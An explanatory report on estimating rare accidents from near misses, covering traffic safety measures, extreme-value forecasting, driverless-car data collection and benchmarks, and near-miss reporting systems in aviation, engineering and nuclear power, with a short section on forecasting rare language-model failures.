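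The most familiar measure of a near miss is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car approaching another from behind, it is the distance between them divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Several studies use this value as the threshold for an alarm.

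Time to collision assumes constant speed and direction, so it can understate or overstate the danger. A car following two metres behind a lorry at the same speed has no finite time to collision, because the gap is not closing, yet light braking by the lorry could cause a crash. A car approaching a red light may have a short time to collision with the queue ahead even though its driver is about to brake normally.

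*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared time to collision with two other measures. One assumes that the car will take evasive action, and the other assumes that nearby vehicles will make the most dangerous possible movements. For simulated crashes, the researchers calculated the last moment at which the car could still escape, then checked which measures had raised an alarm by then. The measure that assumes the worst of other vehicles detected the largest share of dangerous moments, and the one that assumes evasive action was the most accurate overall. The comparison did not cover near misses, because the researchers found no objective way to define them. The number of near misses in a set of recordings therefore depends partly on the measure and the threshold.

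Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a car passes over a spot 0.8 seconds after a pedestrian leaves it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. A gap of zero means they collided. An analyst can measure it from a recording without predicting anybody's movements. But it suits crossing paths better than one car following another, and it misses cases in which a driver swerves or stops short of the shared spot. Neither measure captures how bad the crash would have been. The gap could be half a second for both a bicycle at walking pace and a lorry at 60 miles per hour, but the lorry would do far more harm.

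Successful interventions are even harder to score. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can overrule a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst must reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on how the reconstruction models other drivers.

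Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that when a record counts a monitor's failures without separating them by type, claims based on it can be dangerously optimistic, even if the analyst tries to use it cautiously. Suppose a log of 50,000 decisions includes four mistakes by the monitor: two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log gives only the total, an analyst cannot tell how many dangers the monitor missed.

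### Extending the tail to the crash point

Analysts can use extreme-value statistics to estimate the rate of crashes from the distribution of near misses. They fit a curve to the gaps in the closest encounters and extend it to a gap of zero, which is a crash. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record.

Let X be the severity of an encounter, with larger values meaning more danger. For post-encroachment time, X can be the gap with a minus sign, so that a gap of one second is −1 and a crash is 0. The analyst chooses a high threshold u and keeps only the encounters beyond it. For most common distributions, a theorem shows that what lies beyond a high enough threshold approximately follows a single family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution:

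P(X > u + x | X > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The left side is the probability that an encounter already past the threshold goes at least x further. The scale σ (sigma) sets how quickly this probability falls as x increases, and the shape ξ (xi) sets how the fall changes further out. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), and the probability shrinks by the same proportion with each extra tenth of a second. A positive ξ gives a longer tail, while a negative ξ gives one that ends at x = σ/|ξ|.

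As an invented example, suppose cameras at a junction record 100,000 encounters, and 400 of them have a gap of less than one second. The threshold is then one second from a crash, so x = 1, and suppose that σ is 0.2 seconds. At ξ = 0, the chance that one of the 400 becomes a crash is e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, which gives a forecast of 2.7 crashes. Other values of ξ give very different forecasts:

| Shape ξ | Encounters with a gap under 0.8 s | Encounters with a gap under 0.5 s | Crashes |
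|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 154 | 43 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 147 | 33 | 2.7 |
| −0.1 | 139 | 23 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 131 | 13 | 0 |

The four curves nearly agree where there are many encounters but diverge where there are almost none. Changing ξ lowers the expected number of encounters from 147 to 139, a difference that chance could easily produce, but the same change cuts the crash forecast by a factor of seven. At ξ = −0.2 the curve ends exactly at the crash point, so its shape leads to a forecast of no crashes, even though the cameras recorded 400 close encounters.

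With 400 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05, so a true value of 0 could easily produce an estimate of −0.05 or 0.05. The analyst also has to estimate σ from the same encounters, and the errors in the two estimates partly offset each other. When both errors are included, a rough 95 percent range around the forecast of 2.7 crashes is 1.1 to 6.5. This range assumes that the curve is the right one and the measurements are exact.

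Small measurement errors also affect the forecast. If the cameras overstate every gap by 0.1 seconds, a real crash corresponds to a measured gap of 0.1 seconds. With the same fitted curve at ξ = 0, the forecast rises from 2.7 to 4.4. The choice of threshold can also change the forecast. A threshold of two seconds would supply more encounters, but many would be ordinary driving and could distort the fit. A threshold of half a second would leave only a few dozen encounters.

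The most basic assumption is that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses. Suppose attentive drivers produce all 400 close encounters and always brake in time, while one driver in 20,000 does not see the other road user. Such drivers might cause up to five crashes in 100,000 encounters but few near misses. A curve fitted to the attentive drivers could not predict those crashes. The same problem arises with an automated car that usually brakes late but safely and occasionally fails to recognise an object.

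### Forecasts checked against recorded crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the method in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). They measured gaps between vehicles on crossing paths at junctions with traffic lights and used them to forecast right-angle collisions. At seven of 12 sites, the forecast fell within the range that historical crash records made plausible.

This is encouraging but modest support. Junction crashes are so rare that the plausible ranges are wide, and accurate forecasts would have fallen inside them at nearly every site. The forecasts were also very uncertain because the observation periods were short. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash records. If the method's assumptions hold, which the simulation cannot show, a city could learn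 about a dangerous junction in weeks rather than years.

Other evidence concerns individual drivers. Guo and colleagues cite work by Simons-Morton and others showing that teenagers who brake, accelerate or swerve hard more often have a higher risk of crashing. But that work counted crashes and near crashes together, so the result partly shows that one sign of risky driving predicts another. A measure that correctly identifies the riskier drivers may still give a poor estimate of how many crashes they will have.

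Accident forecasts based on near misses are harder to check when the outcome is more serious. The largest American study of everyday driving, described by Guo and colleagues, recorded about 2,000 crashes in more than a million hours, which is enough to study crashes in general, but few of them were fatal. Checking a forecast of fatal crashes for a single driverless fleet would face the same shortage of data that made near misses attractive.

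### Heinrich's ratio

Inferring serious accidents from minor ones is a much older idea than extreme-value forecasting. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw these ratios as a triangle and conclude that reducing the minor events at the bottom will proportionally reduce deaths at the top.

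In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety engineer Fred Manuele disputes both Heinrich's evidence and his conclusion. Heinrich's original records do not survive, so nobody can check the ratio. Manuele also argues that many serious injuries come from particular hazards, such as work at height or with high-energy equipment, so reducing minor injuries does not necessarily reduce serious ones. For example, a factory can halve the number of cut fingers without making an explosion less likely.

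Waymo's figures are a useful modern test of whether the ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes is the same for different kinds of driver, because they cover two kinds in the same places. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 1,023 injury crashes, of which about 58, or one in 18, would have caused a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had 182 injury crashes, of which three, or one in 61, were that serious. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones.

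Chance could produce a serious-injury count of three even if the long-run average were as high as 8.8, but Waymo's ratio would still be about 21 at that average. The adjustment for unreported crashes raises the human injury count but not the human serious-injury count, and without the adjustment the human ratio falls to about 12. The ratios therefore appear to differ even after allowing for chance and under-reporting.

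The mix of crashes explains at least part of the difference. Crashes between vehicles at intersections make up 39 percent of the injury crashes in the human estimate but 8 percent of Waymo's. Rear-end crashes make up 17 percent of the human estimate and 48 percent of Waymo's. Intersection crashes also tend to be more violent. The human estimate includes 60 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 34 per 100 for rear-end crashes. A fleet that has mostly eliminated intersection crashes but still has many of its rear-end crashes will therefore have a different overall ratio of airbag crashes to injury crashes.

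However, the claim that near misses and accidents occur in a fixed ratio is stronger than the claim that they share causes. Near misses can have the same causes as severe accidents even if the number of near misses per accident varies from place to place. Wright and van der Schaaf distinguish the two claims in *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004). In their study of British railways, they found largely similar causes for events with different outcomes.

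Feng Guo and other researchers at Virginia Tech reached a similar conclusion about driving in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2010). In recordings from 100 cars with cameras and sensors, they found no evidence that crashes and near crashes had different causes. Including near crashes made their estimates of how much each factor raised the risk more precise, but tended to make them too low. This may be because alert drivers are more likely to avoid a potential crash, so lapses of attention are less common in near crashes than in crashes.

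Analysts have to check whether each type of near miss has the same cause as the accident they want to predict. A car that drives into a construction closure when nobody is in its way could make the same mistake when a worker is there. The two events share a cause, so an analyst could estimate the risk of hitting a worker from the number of entries and the fraction of the time that workers are in a car's path. Waymo's low-speed collisions with chains and gates provide no comparable information about closures. Counting those collisions and the closure entries together as minor incidents would hide this difference.

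### Failures too rare to sample in language models

Developers of language models have the same problem, because users see far more output than testers do. If a developer tests 100,000 replies and finds no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about three in 100,000. A service that produces ten million replies a day could still have 300 failures a day.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Unlike with traffic, researchers can therefore often measure how likely an unwanted reply was even if it did not appear. If a question has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the model will usually pass a test on it, but the probability shows how close the model came to failing, much as a measured gap does in a near miss.

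*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) used these probabilities to forecast failures in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It estimated the probability for each question in a test set, fitted an extreme-value curve to the largest probabilities, and extended the curve to much larger numbers of questions. In a simplified, invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 questions has a one in a million chance of producing a failure, the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of ten million has a one in 100 chance. The paper found that its forecasts could hold for up to 1,000 times as many questions as it had tested.

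A complementary approach is to estimate the rare probability more accurately for a single question. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, using a small model that writes children's stories. Their harmless stand-in for failure was a story that a standard readability formula scores as very hard to read, and they estimated how often the model produces one. Their program repeatedly cuts a story short, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects it by a rule that favours difficult text. It then weights the stories to correct for that rule and recover the original probability, a form of importance sampling.

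A third method divides a rare event into more common steps. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from subset simulation, which structural engineers have used for more than two decades. To estimate a probability of one in 100,000, the program first finds the tenth of cases that come closest to failure. It then generates new cases within that tenth, finds the closest tenth of those, and repeats the process. Five steps, each with a probability of one in ten, multiply to one in 100,000. This takes about 100,000 trials, whereas direct sampling needs about ten million for an error of 10 percent.

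The method needs a score for how close each case is to failure, as a traffic study needs a measure of the gap. Engineers usually design the score by hand, which is difficult when nobody knows what an approaching failure looks like. Wang and colleagues instead derive it from a neural network's internal representations of earlier successes and failures. They tested the method on misread handwritten digits, where they could sample enough cases to know the true failure rate. The average error of their estimates was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation.

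Estimates for language models were harder to check. Estimates of how often conversations would break a safety policy differed from reference values by an average of 2.6 percent, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent, so the close match does not show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6 percent. The estimates also depend on who is using the model, so Wang and colleagues make the share of users with harmful intentions an explicit input. A failure rate measured among mostly ordinary users can be far too low for a group with more people trying to cause harm.

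## Finding rare events in the records of working systems

Engineers have to find and collect near misses before they can use them to make forecasts. A car with eight cameras, each taking ten pictures a second, produces 288,000 pictures an hour, almost all of ordinary driving. People cannot look through them all, so software selects which to keep. If the software does not keep an event, the engineers who train the next model never see it.

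### From the camera to the training set

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes how a car can make this choice itself. Its example is tunnel exits, which a car's vision model may handle poorly. Engineers gather perhaps a hundred or a thousand pictures of tunnel exits and train a small classifier to recognise them. To save computing, the classifier works from the internal output of the neural network that already runs in the car. Tesla can send the classifier to the fleet wirelessly without changing the driving software, and each car then scores its own camera images.

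When a score passes a threshold, the car uploads the pictures with details such as its location, speed and steering angle. People review and label the uploads, engineers add them to the training data, and the retrained model goes back to the cars. The patent allows extra conditions, such as a limit of one example per car every 30 minutes or a requirement that the driver has recently switched off an automated feature.

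Engineers call a rule that saves a recording a trigger. The recording has to begin before the trigger fires, or it will show the outcome without the cause. For collisions and traffic violations, *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which collects training cases in a driving simulator, keeps the two seconds before and the two seconds after a corrective program takes over. A car at 60 miles per hour travels only 54 metres in two seconds, so the recording may leave out the first warning sign for a lane closure. Waymo's published clips are 20 seconds long.

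People make a further selection after the upload. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers, who mark up video for training, and a former engineer. Three of them described a team that reviewed near misses with pedestrians, in clips that most colleagues did not have permission to see. Four said that managers often began new projects after news reports or social media posts, including one on railway crossings after reports of Teslas failing to stop at them. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. If the accounts are right, an error that a bystander films may get attention sooner than an equally dangerous one that only the car recorded.

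### What triggers catch and miss

**Hard braking** is easy to detect because the car's motion sensors measure it directly. Drivers also brake hard for harmless reasons, such as a light that has just changed, so engineers may add a condition. In *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*, Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner (2026) wrote a trigger that fires when a car brakes and its front camera image is dark. They measured how quickly a small on-board computer could run the trigger, but not whether the recordings would improve a driving model. Any trigger based on braking misses cars that should have braked but did not, such as one that drives steadily into an empty closed lane.

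**A short time to collision** can reveal danger even if nobody reacts. *RoG-DAgger* uses a stricter version, in which a model predicts the time to a collision if the car makes an emergency stop. The trigger fires immediately if the predicted time is less than one second. Between 1 and 1.5 seconds, it fires only if the program also finds a safe alternative path in two of four consecutive frames, which helps to screen out momentary errors. Such a trigger fails when the car does not detect the road user it is about to hit.

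The same study has a trigger for stuck cars, which fires when a car has stood almost still for ten seconds while an expert program would have driven on. Measures of closeness can miss this failure because a stuck car may not be near anything.

**A human takeover** adds the driver's judgement. The former Tesla staff described clips in which drivers took control at the last second because the software had not recognised pedestrians in a crosswalk. Researchers can also provoke takeovers. *survAIval* (2023), a simulator study, stopped training the car's vision network early, and the safety driver had to intervene every 3.34 kilometres on average. This produces cases quickly, but a fully trained network might handle some of them. On real roads, drivers also take over to park or because they feel uneasy, and the recording alone may not show whether the car would have coped. Driverless taxis can't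 provide this kind of record because nobody is at the wheel.

**Model uncertainty** can be estimated from the probabilities a network assigns to its answers. The Uber vehicle in Tempe kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and a trigger that looks for such changes would have fired. It would not fire for a network that is confidently wrong. Another approach is to train a detector only on normal driving, so that it flags whatever looks different. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, point out that until engineers retrain such a detector, "normal" means whatever its original training data contained.

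In **shadow mode**, a person drives while a model with no control of the car receives the car's sensor data and computes what it would do. The car saves a recording when the model's choice differs from the driver's by more than a set amount, for example when the driver slows for a closed lane and the model would have carried on. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to explicitly propose this for mass-produced cars. The method can reveal a serious error in the model without the error endangering anyone, and it can collect data even when owners never use automated driving.

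Most disagreements are probably harmless, because there are usually several acceptable ways to drive. Suppose a driver and a model differ over something trivial once in 100 miles, and the model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles. Only about one recording in 1,000 then contains a dangerous error, and somebody has to find it. The car also saves no recording when the driver and the model make the same mistake, because they agree.

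All these triggers work without regard to what has already been saved. A fixed rule saves a first recording of an escaped horse, which may be very useful, but also a five-hundredth picture of the same roadworks, which is nearly useless. Reis and colleagues propose that each car keep a running summary of what the dataset already contains, compare it with what engineers want, and save whatever brings the two closer. They outline the method mathematically and leave tests on real vehicles to future work. Tesla's limit of one example per half hour is a much simpler way to reduce repetition.

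### Waymo's search through stored driving

Waymo built its WOD-E2E dataset by searching stored driving logs. Xu and colleagues defined ten kinds of scene, plus a category for everything else. The criteria for construction zones, for example, include a road closure that changes the car's route, a person in uniform directing traffic, and an abnormal road surface. Most of the search rules use labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the logs, giving each object's position, motion and likely path. For one category, the team used Gemini, a Google model that can interpret pictures as well as text, to search for particular unusual objects.

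In Waymo's trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, this search left 6,888 miles, or about 0.11 percent, and human review reduced the share to 0.03 percent. The search makes human review possible because, if the cars averaged 25 miles per hour, it cuts the viewing time from about 256,000 hours to about 275.

The rules can find only what the labelling software detected. If the software labelled a fallen ladder as a road marking, a rule for debris would miss it. The search could therefore miss the cars' worst perception errors, because the labelling software could misidentify the same objects. Gemini provides a partly independent check, but only for objects that somebody thought to ask about.

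The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, or about 22 hours, although the paper gives the total as 12 hours. It is split into 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing, and some cities appear only in the test set. Xu and colleagues do not say that the segments came from the logs in the mileage trial, so the 0.03 percent describes only how rare such scenes are and does not explain how the researchers got 4,021 segments.

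### Scoring a case with several good answers

A log records what one driver did, but a rare case often allows several good responses. If a scooter falls over ahead, a car might brake behind it or steer round it, and a test that measures distance from the recorded path would penalise the one the driver did not choose. Among 19 early entries to Waymo's public competition, closeness to the recorded path was only mildly related to Waymo's score based on human ratings.

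To produce the ratings, a reviewer picks the moment when the car must decide what to do. A model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to fewer than 12 clearly different ones. The reviewer then chooses three, including at least one good path. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or poor progress. Reviewers may deduct more when a path has several faults.

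These deductions give a safety fault only a small penalty. A path with one near miss and no other fault keeps 8 points, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a path is safe.

A competing model's planned path earns points by staying close to one of the three. The rule compares positions after three and five seconds:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

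Here s is the reviewers' score for a path, and d is the larger of the model's sideways and lengthwise errors after each is divided by an allowance. Above about 25 miles per hour, the allowances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. They are smaller at lower speeds. The rule takes the best match among the three paths, averages the two moments, and sets any result below 4 to 4.

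Suppose a model's plan is 1.2 metres to one side of a 10-point path after both three and five seconds, with no lengthwise error. At three seconds d is 1.2, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. At five seconds the plan is within the allowance and scores 10, which makes the average 8.2.

Waymo's baseline is a version of Gemini that takes only the current camera images, the car's recent motion and a direction such as "go left" as input. On an internal test, a basic version scored 7.14. Training on WOD-E2E raised this to 7.22, adding more cameras to 7.30, and generating several plans to 7.39. In the competition, a small network called Swin-Trajectory scored 7.543, slightly above the baseline entry. Poutine scored 7.986, the best of the models Xu and colleagues describe.

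These differences look small partly because the scale starts at 4. A model that turns right when all three paths turn left still gets 4 points. Poutine's average also doesn't show whether it does fairly well in every scene or fails often. If the best path were always worth 10, the same average could come from a score near 8 in every scene, or from 10 in two thirds of the scenes and 4 in the rest. Poutine's training also used this score as the reward, so part of its lead may reflect skill at the test.

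### Keeping only events that changed the car's behaviour

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection from the logs of Motional, a driverless-car developer. Gemini 3.1 Pro examined more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds, which engineers had already filtered, and scored each from 1 to 10 for difficulty. Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72 percent of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds, each centred on a moment of decision.

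The experts' 81.72 percent is much higher than the 30 percent that Waymo's reviewers kept, but the two searches started from different material and defined an interesting event differently, so the percentages don't show which search was better. The Motional search also used only the front camera, at one picture per second, so it could miss a cyclist approaching from the side or a very brief event.

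A more important condition in Gemini's instructions was that something unusual had to change what the car did, for example by making it brake, wait or change lane. A dog sitting quietly on the pavement does not qualify. The condition removes many uninteresting clips, but it can also remove the most serious failures. If a car drives past a worker at speed because it has not noticed the worker, its behaviour does not change, and the clip may score too low for an expert to see. Such a search could miss Waymo's cars entering closures for the same reason.

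Even this selection contains few extreme events. About 81 percent of the final clips scored 5 or 6, which indicates a clear adjustment without an immediate conflict. Only 0.4 percent, about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10, which indicates an imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard.

Huang and colleagues score plans from 0 to 100, giving half the weight to similarity with the recorded path. They then multiply the result by measures of avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area. An unsafe plan therefore loses far more than it would under Waymo's deductions, but a car that sensibly leaves the road to avoid a crash also loses points. A model trained only on the recorded paths scored 64.98, and added training on descriptions of the scene, the decision and the risks of other actions raised its score to 73.09.

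### Recording from outside the vehicle

Roadside cameras can record rare events even when no car detects a problem. In *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events*, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) used four cameras to record traffic for 128 days at a motorway test site near Munich. Their software analysed 12,290 videos of 15 minutes each, containing 831,969 vehicles, and found 3,748 vehicles standing in a driving lane and 120 breakdowns. The published TUM Traffic Accident dataset contains ten crash sequences, including a car overturning and another catching fire.

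The software works in two stages. It first applies rules to the vehicles' movements to detect accidents. If the rules flag one, a neural network examines the images and must detect an accident in at least three consecutive frames. The second stage reduces false alarms, but it cannot recover an event that the rules missed. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the rules detect only rear-end collisions, so the system could miss a car that swerves into a barrier. Running the two stages in parallel would find more accidents, but it would also produce more false alarms and require more computing.

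Airlines have long searched their records in a similar way. In flight-data monitoring, software compares measurements from each flight, such as speed, height and rate of descent, with set limits. It flags landing approaches that are too fast or too steep for analysts to review. A flight that stays just inside every limit can still be unusual and go unflagged. But an aircraft's recorder stores numbers for the whole flight, which take up far less space than video, so the airline can apply a new rule to old flights. New rules can't be applied to video that a car didn't select and has since deleted.

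### Labelling costs and privacy

Labelling adds to the expense of storage. The ten crash sequences from Munich have 48,144 labelled frames with 387,936 boxes around vehicles and other objects, an average of nearly 39,000 boxes per crash. Software can draw many of these boxes, but people have to check them, and automatic labels are least reliable in unusual scenes. Reuters reported that Tesla had about 300 labelling staff in Utah by mid-2025, and that turnover was high because the work was monotonous and generally poorly paid.

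The recordings also show people who never agreed to appear in them. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* says that the company does not link camera data from these vehicles with other data that would identify a passer-by, and that the vehicles cannot recognise faces. A clip with a time and place can still reveal, for example, that a particular neighbour was leaving a clinic. Blurring faces lowers the risk, but it can also hide whether a pedestrian was looking at the car.

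### Estimating how many events nobody found

Human review shows how many of the selected events are false alarms but gives no information about the driving that the software discarded. Waymo's 0.03 percent is a minimum because reviewers looked only at the 6,888 selected miles and not at the other 6,384,124.

A company can check a random sample of the records it discarded. If reviewers watched 30,000 discarded miles and found nothing unusual, the rule of three would put the upper bound at one unusual mile in 10,000. Waymo's logs could then still contain up to about 640 missed miles, compared with the roughly 2,070 that reviewers kept. Watching the sample at 25 miles per hour would take 1,200 hours, more than four times as long as the selection took.

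Capture-recapture is a cheaper method, which biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what fraction of a new catch carries a mark. Two detectors can play the parts of the two catches. Suppose that a braking trigger finds 200 real events in a set of recordings, a shadow-mode trigger finds 150, and 60 events are in both lists. The braking trigger has found 60 of the other trigger's 150, or 40 percent. If it finds 40 percent of all events, its 200 imply a total of 500:

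total ≈ (200 × 150) / 60 = 500

Together the triggers found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different events, so about 210 were missed by both. Allowing only for chance, the rough 95 percent range for the total is 420 to 580.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that an event in one list is no more likely than any other to be in the second. In practice, a pedestrian who steps out in daylight may set off both detectors, and a car that drives smoothly into an empty closure may set off neither. If both detectors missed another 500 events, the two lists and their overlap would be the same, and the estimate would still be 500 when the true total was 1,000.

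Detectors with different specialities cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If one mostly finds rear-end conflicts and the other mostly finds conflicts with pedestrians, they will share few events however thorough they are. With an overlap of 10, the same formula gives 3,000. False alarms also inflate the total, because two detectors seldom raise the same one. If 50 of the 200 events and 30 of the 150 were false and none of these appeared in both lists, the correct estimate would be 150 × 120 / 60, or 300.

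Detectors that use different evidence are less likely to miss the same events. A roadside camera can record a car entering a road closure even if the car's own software detected nothing, and a road worker may report an entry that neither system flagged. If two triggers rely on the same perception software, both will probably miss a pedestrian that the software fails to detect.

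## Collecting near-miss reports and sharing them

A person who took part in an event can describe things that no sensor records. Before January 2025, helicopter crews flying past Washington's Reagan National Airport routinely told controllers that they could see an approaching airliner and would keep clear of it. An Army instructor later told investigators that he sometimes said this before he had spotted the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away. The radio call would have sounded normal and the radar would have shown nothing wrong, so only the pilot knew he was taking a shortcut. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), included his account in her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

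People can also report a misunderstanding. Three Army pilots said they had assumed that the altitude limits on the helicopter routes kept them clear of airliners, but the limits were not designed to do that. People can also report a hazard before anything has happened, such as two charts that disagree or a wrong figure in a calculation. Automatic triggers miss these cases because there is no event to detect.

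### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident and told only its own pilots about it. That December a TWA flight crashed near Washington in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised this and asked NASA to act as a neutral third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

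NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process. Pilots, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers, controllers and drone crews can all send a report, online or by post. In return, a pilot who broke a rule escapes a fine or suspension under four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
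- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA may still record a violation, and controllers have a separate programme with its own terms. The offer also affects what people report, because it gives a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude a stronger personal reason to write to NASA than it gives a pilot who has only noticed a confusing sign.

Two analysts, typically retired or working pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If it describes a current hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever can correct it. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis. For these, an analyst classifies the event under standard headings and may telephone the reporter first. NASA returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name and address, which serves as proof of reporting.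 It then removes the remaining identifying details, destroys the original and adds the anonymous version to a public database.

By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. In one case an FAA office found that pilots and controllers had charts showing different versions of the same holding pattern, and arranged a correction. In another, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marked a closed area. NASA cannot order such changes, only inform the organisation responsible.

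### Why reports do not give a rate

The number of reports depends on how many events occur and how many of them people report. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold increase that does not reflect an equal increase in danger. Reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and had nearly recovered by 2023. A new online form, a publicised accident or a change in the protection offered can also affect the total.

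Analysts narrow the public database further by choosing which reports to process fully. An older article by InvestigateWest, an American news organisation, said that about 20 percent of reports were fully processed and quoted the system's director as saying that its funding had not risen since 1997. If analysts favour novel hazards, a familiar hazard could appear less often in the database even as it becomes more common on the flight deck.

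Some kinds of events are almost always reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, through at least 11 channels. A bird strike often leaves physical evidence, and several people may have reason to report it, whereas a misheard instruction that the pilot corrects a moment later leaves much less evidence.

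For training a model, the lack of measurements in near-miss reports is a bigger obstacle than not knowing how often near misses happen. Training a driving model requires camera images, positions and speeds, but a reporter may write only that another car "came out of nowhere". Removing the date and names protects the reporter but makes it hard to find the matching radar or video recording. A trusted intermediary could attach the recording before removing the identities, although a detailed recording may itself reveal who was involved.

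### Buildings and nuclear plants

CROSS, now short for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, began in Britain in 2005 and applies the ASRS model to structural engineering. Its staff remove names and other identifying details from each report, a panel of experienced engineers adds comments, and CROSS publishes both together. CROSS can offer reporters confidentiality but not immunity, because it is not a regulator.

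Reports matter even more in structural engineering than in aviation, because most buildings carry no sensors and a weak one may stand for decades without moving. If a checker notices that a designer has left the weight of a roof garden out of a calculation, the designer corrects the drawing, and the finished building shows no trace of the error. Engineers elsewhere can learn from it only if someone reports it.

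Nuclear reporting is more often mandatory. American plant operators must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a written report on specified kinds of event, usually within 60 days, and the report names the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

The nuclear industry learned at Three Mile Island what can happen when a warning from a near miss doesn't reach other plants. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recognised the problem after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at low power. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor wrote a memo warning that the same mistake could be much more serious elsewhere. The warning did not reach the operators of Three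 Mile Island, who made the same mistake in March 1979. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

American regulators now estimate how close such events came to damaging a reactor core. They put the reported failures into a mathematical model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining equipment would also have failed. Suppose a plant has three emergency pumps, needs only one, and finds that two have been broken for a month. If the chance of needing a pump that month was one in 1,000 and the third pump fails once in 100 attempts, the probability of core damage was one in 100,000. The regulators' threshold for an accident precursor is one in a million, so this event would qualify easily.

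Unlike time to collision, this method can score a near miss in which nothing moved. But it requires a list of the plant's safeguards and a failure rate for each. Engineers have failure rates for pumps and valves, but nothing comparable for a learned perception system, whose failures depend on what is in front of the camera.

### Turning a report into a test

A near-miss report without measurements can still help engineers design a test. For example, a road worker might report that a driverless car followed a lorry through a gap in the cones. An engineer can build that scene in a simulator and choose the missing details, such as the car's speed, the spacing of the cones and the lighting. The report then serves as a simulation seed, a starting description from which a program generates many variations. These variations show whether the car can fail in such a scene but not how often it will,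 because the engineer chose the speeds and distances rather than measuring them.

*Generating Effective Test Cases for Self-Driving Cars from Police Reports* (Gambi, Huynh and Fraser, 2019) describes a program that extracts the roads, vehicles and movements from the text of police crash reports and rebuilds the crashes in a driving simulator within minutes. The researchers checked the quality of the reconstructions partly through a study with 34 participants. The resulting tests exposed several weaknesses in a driving program that ordinary scenes had not revealed. Police crash reports usually include a sketch and measured damage, so an engineer would have to fill in more details when working from a near-miss report.

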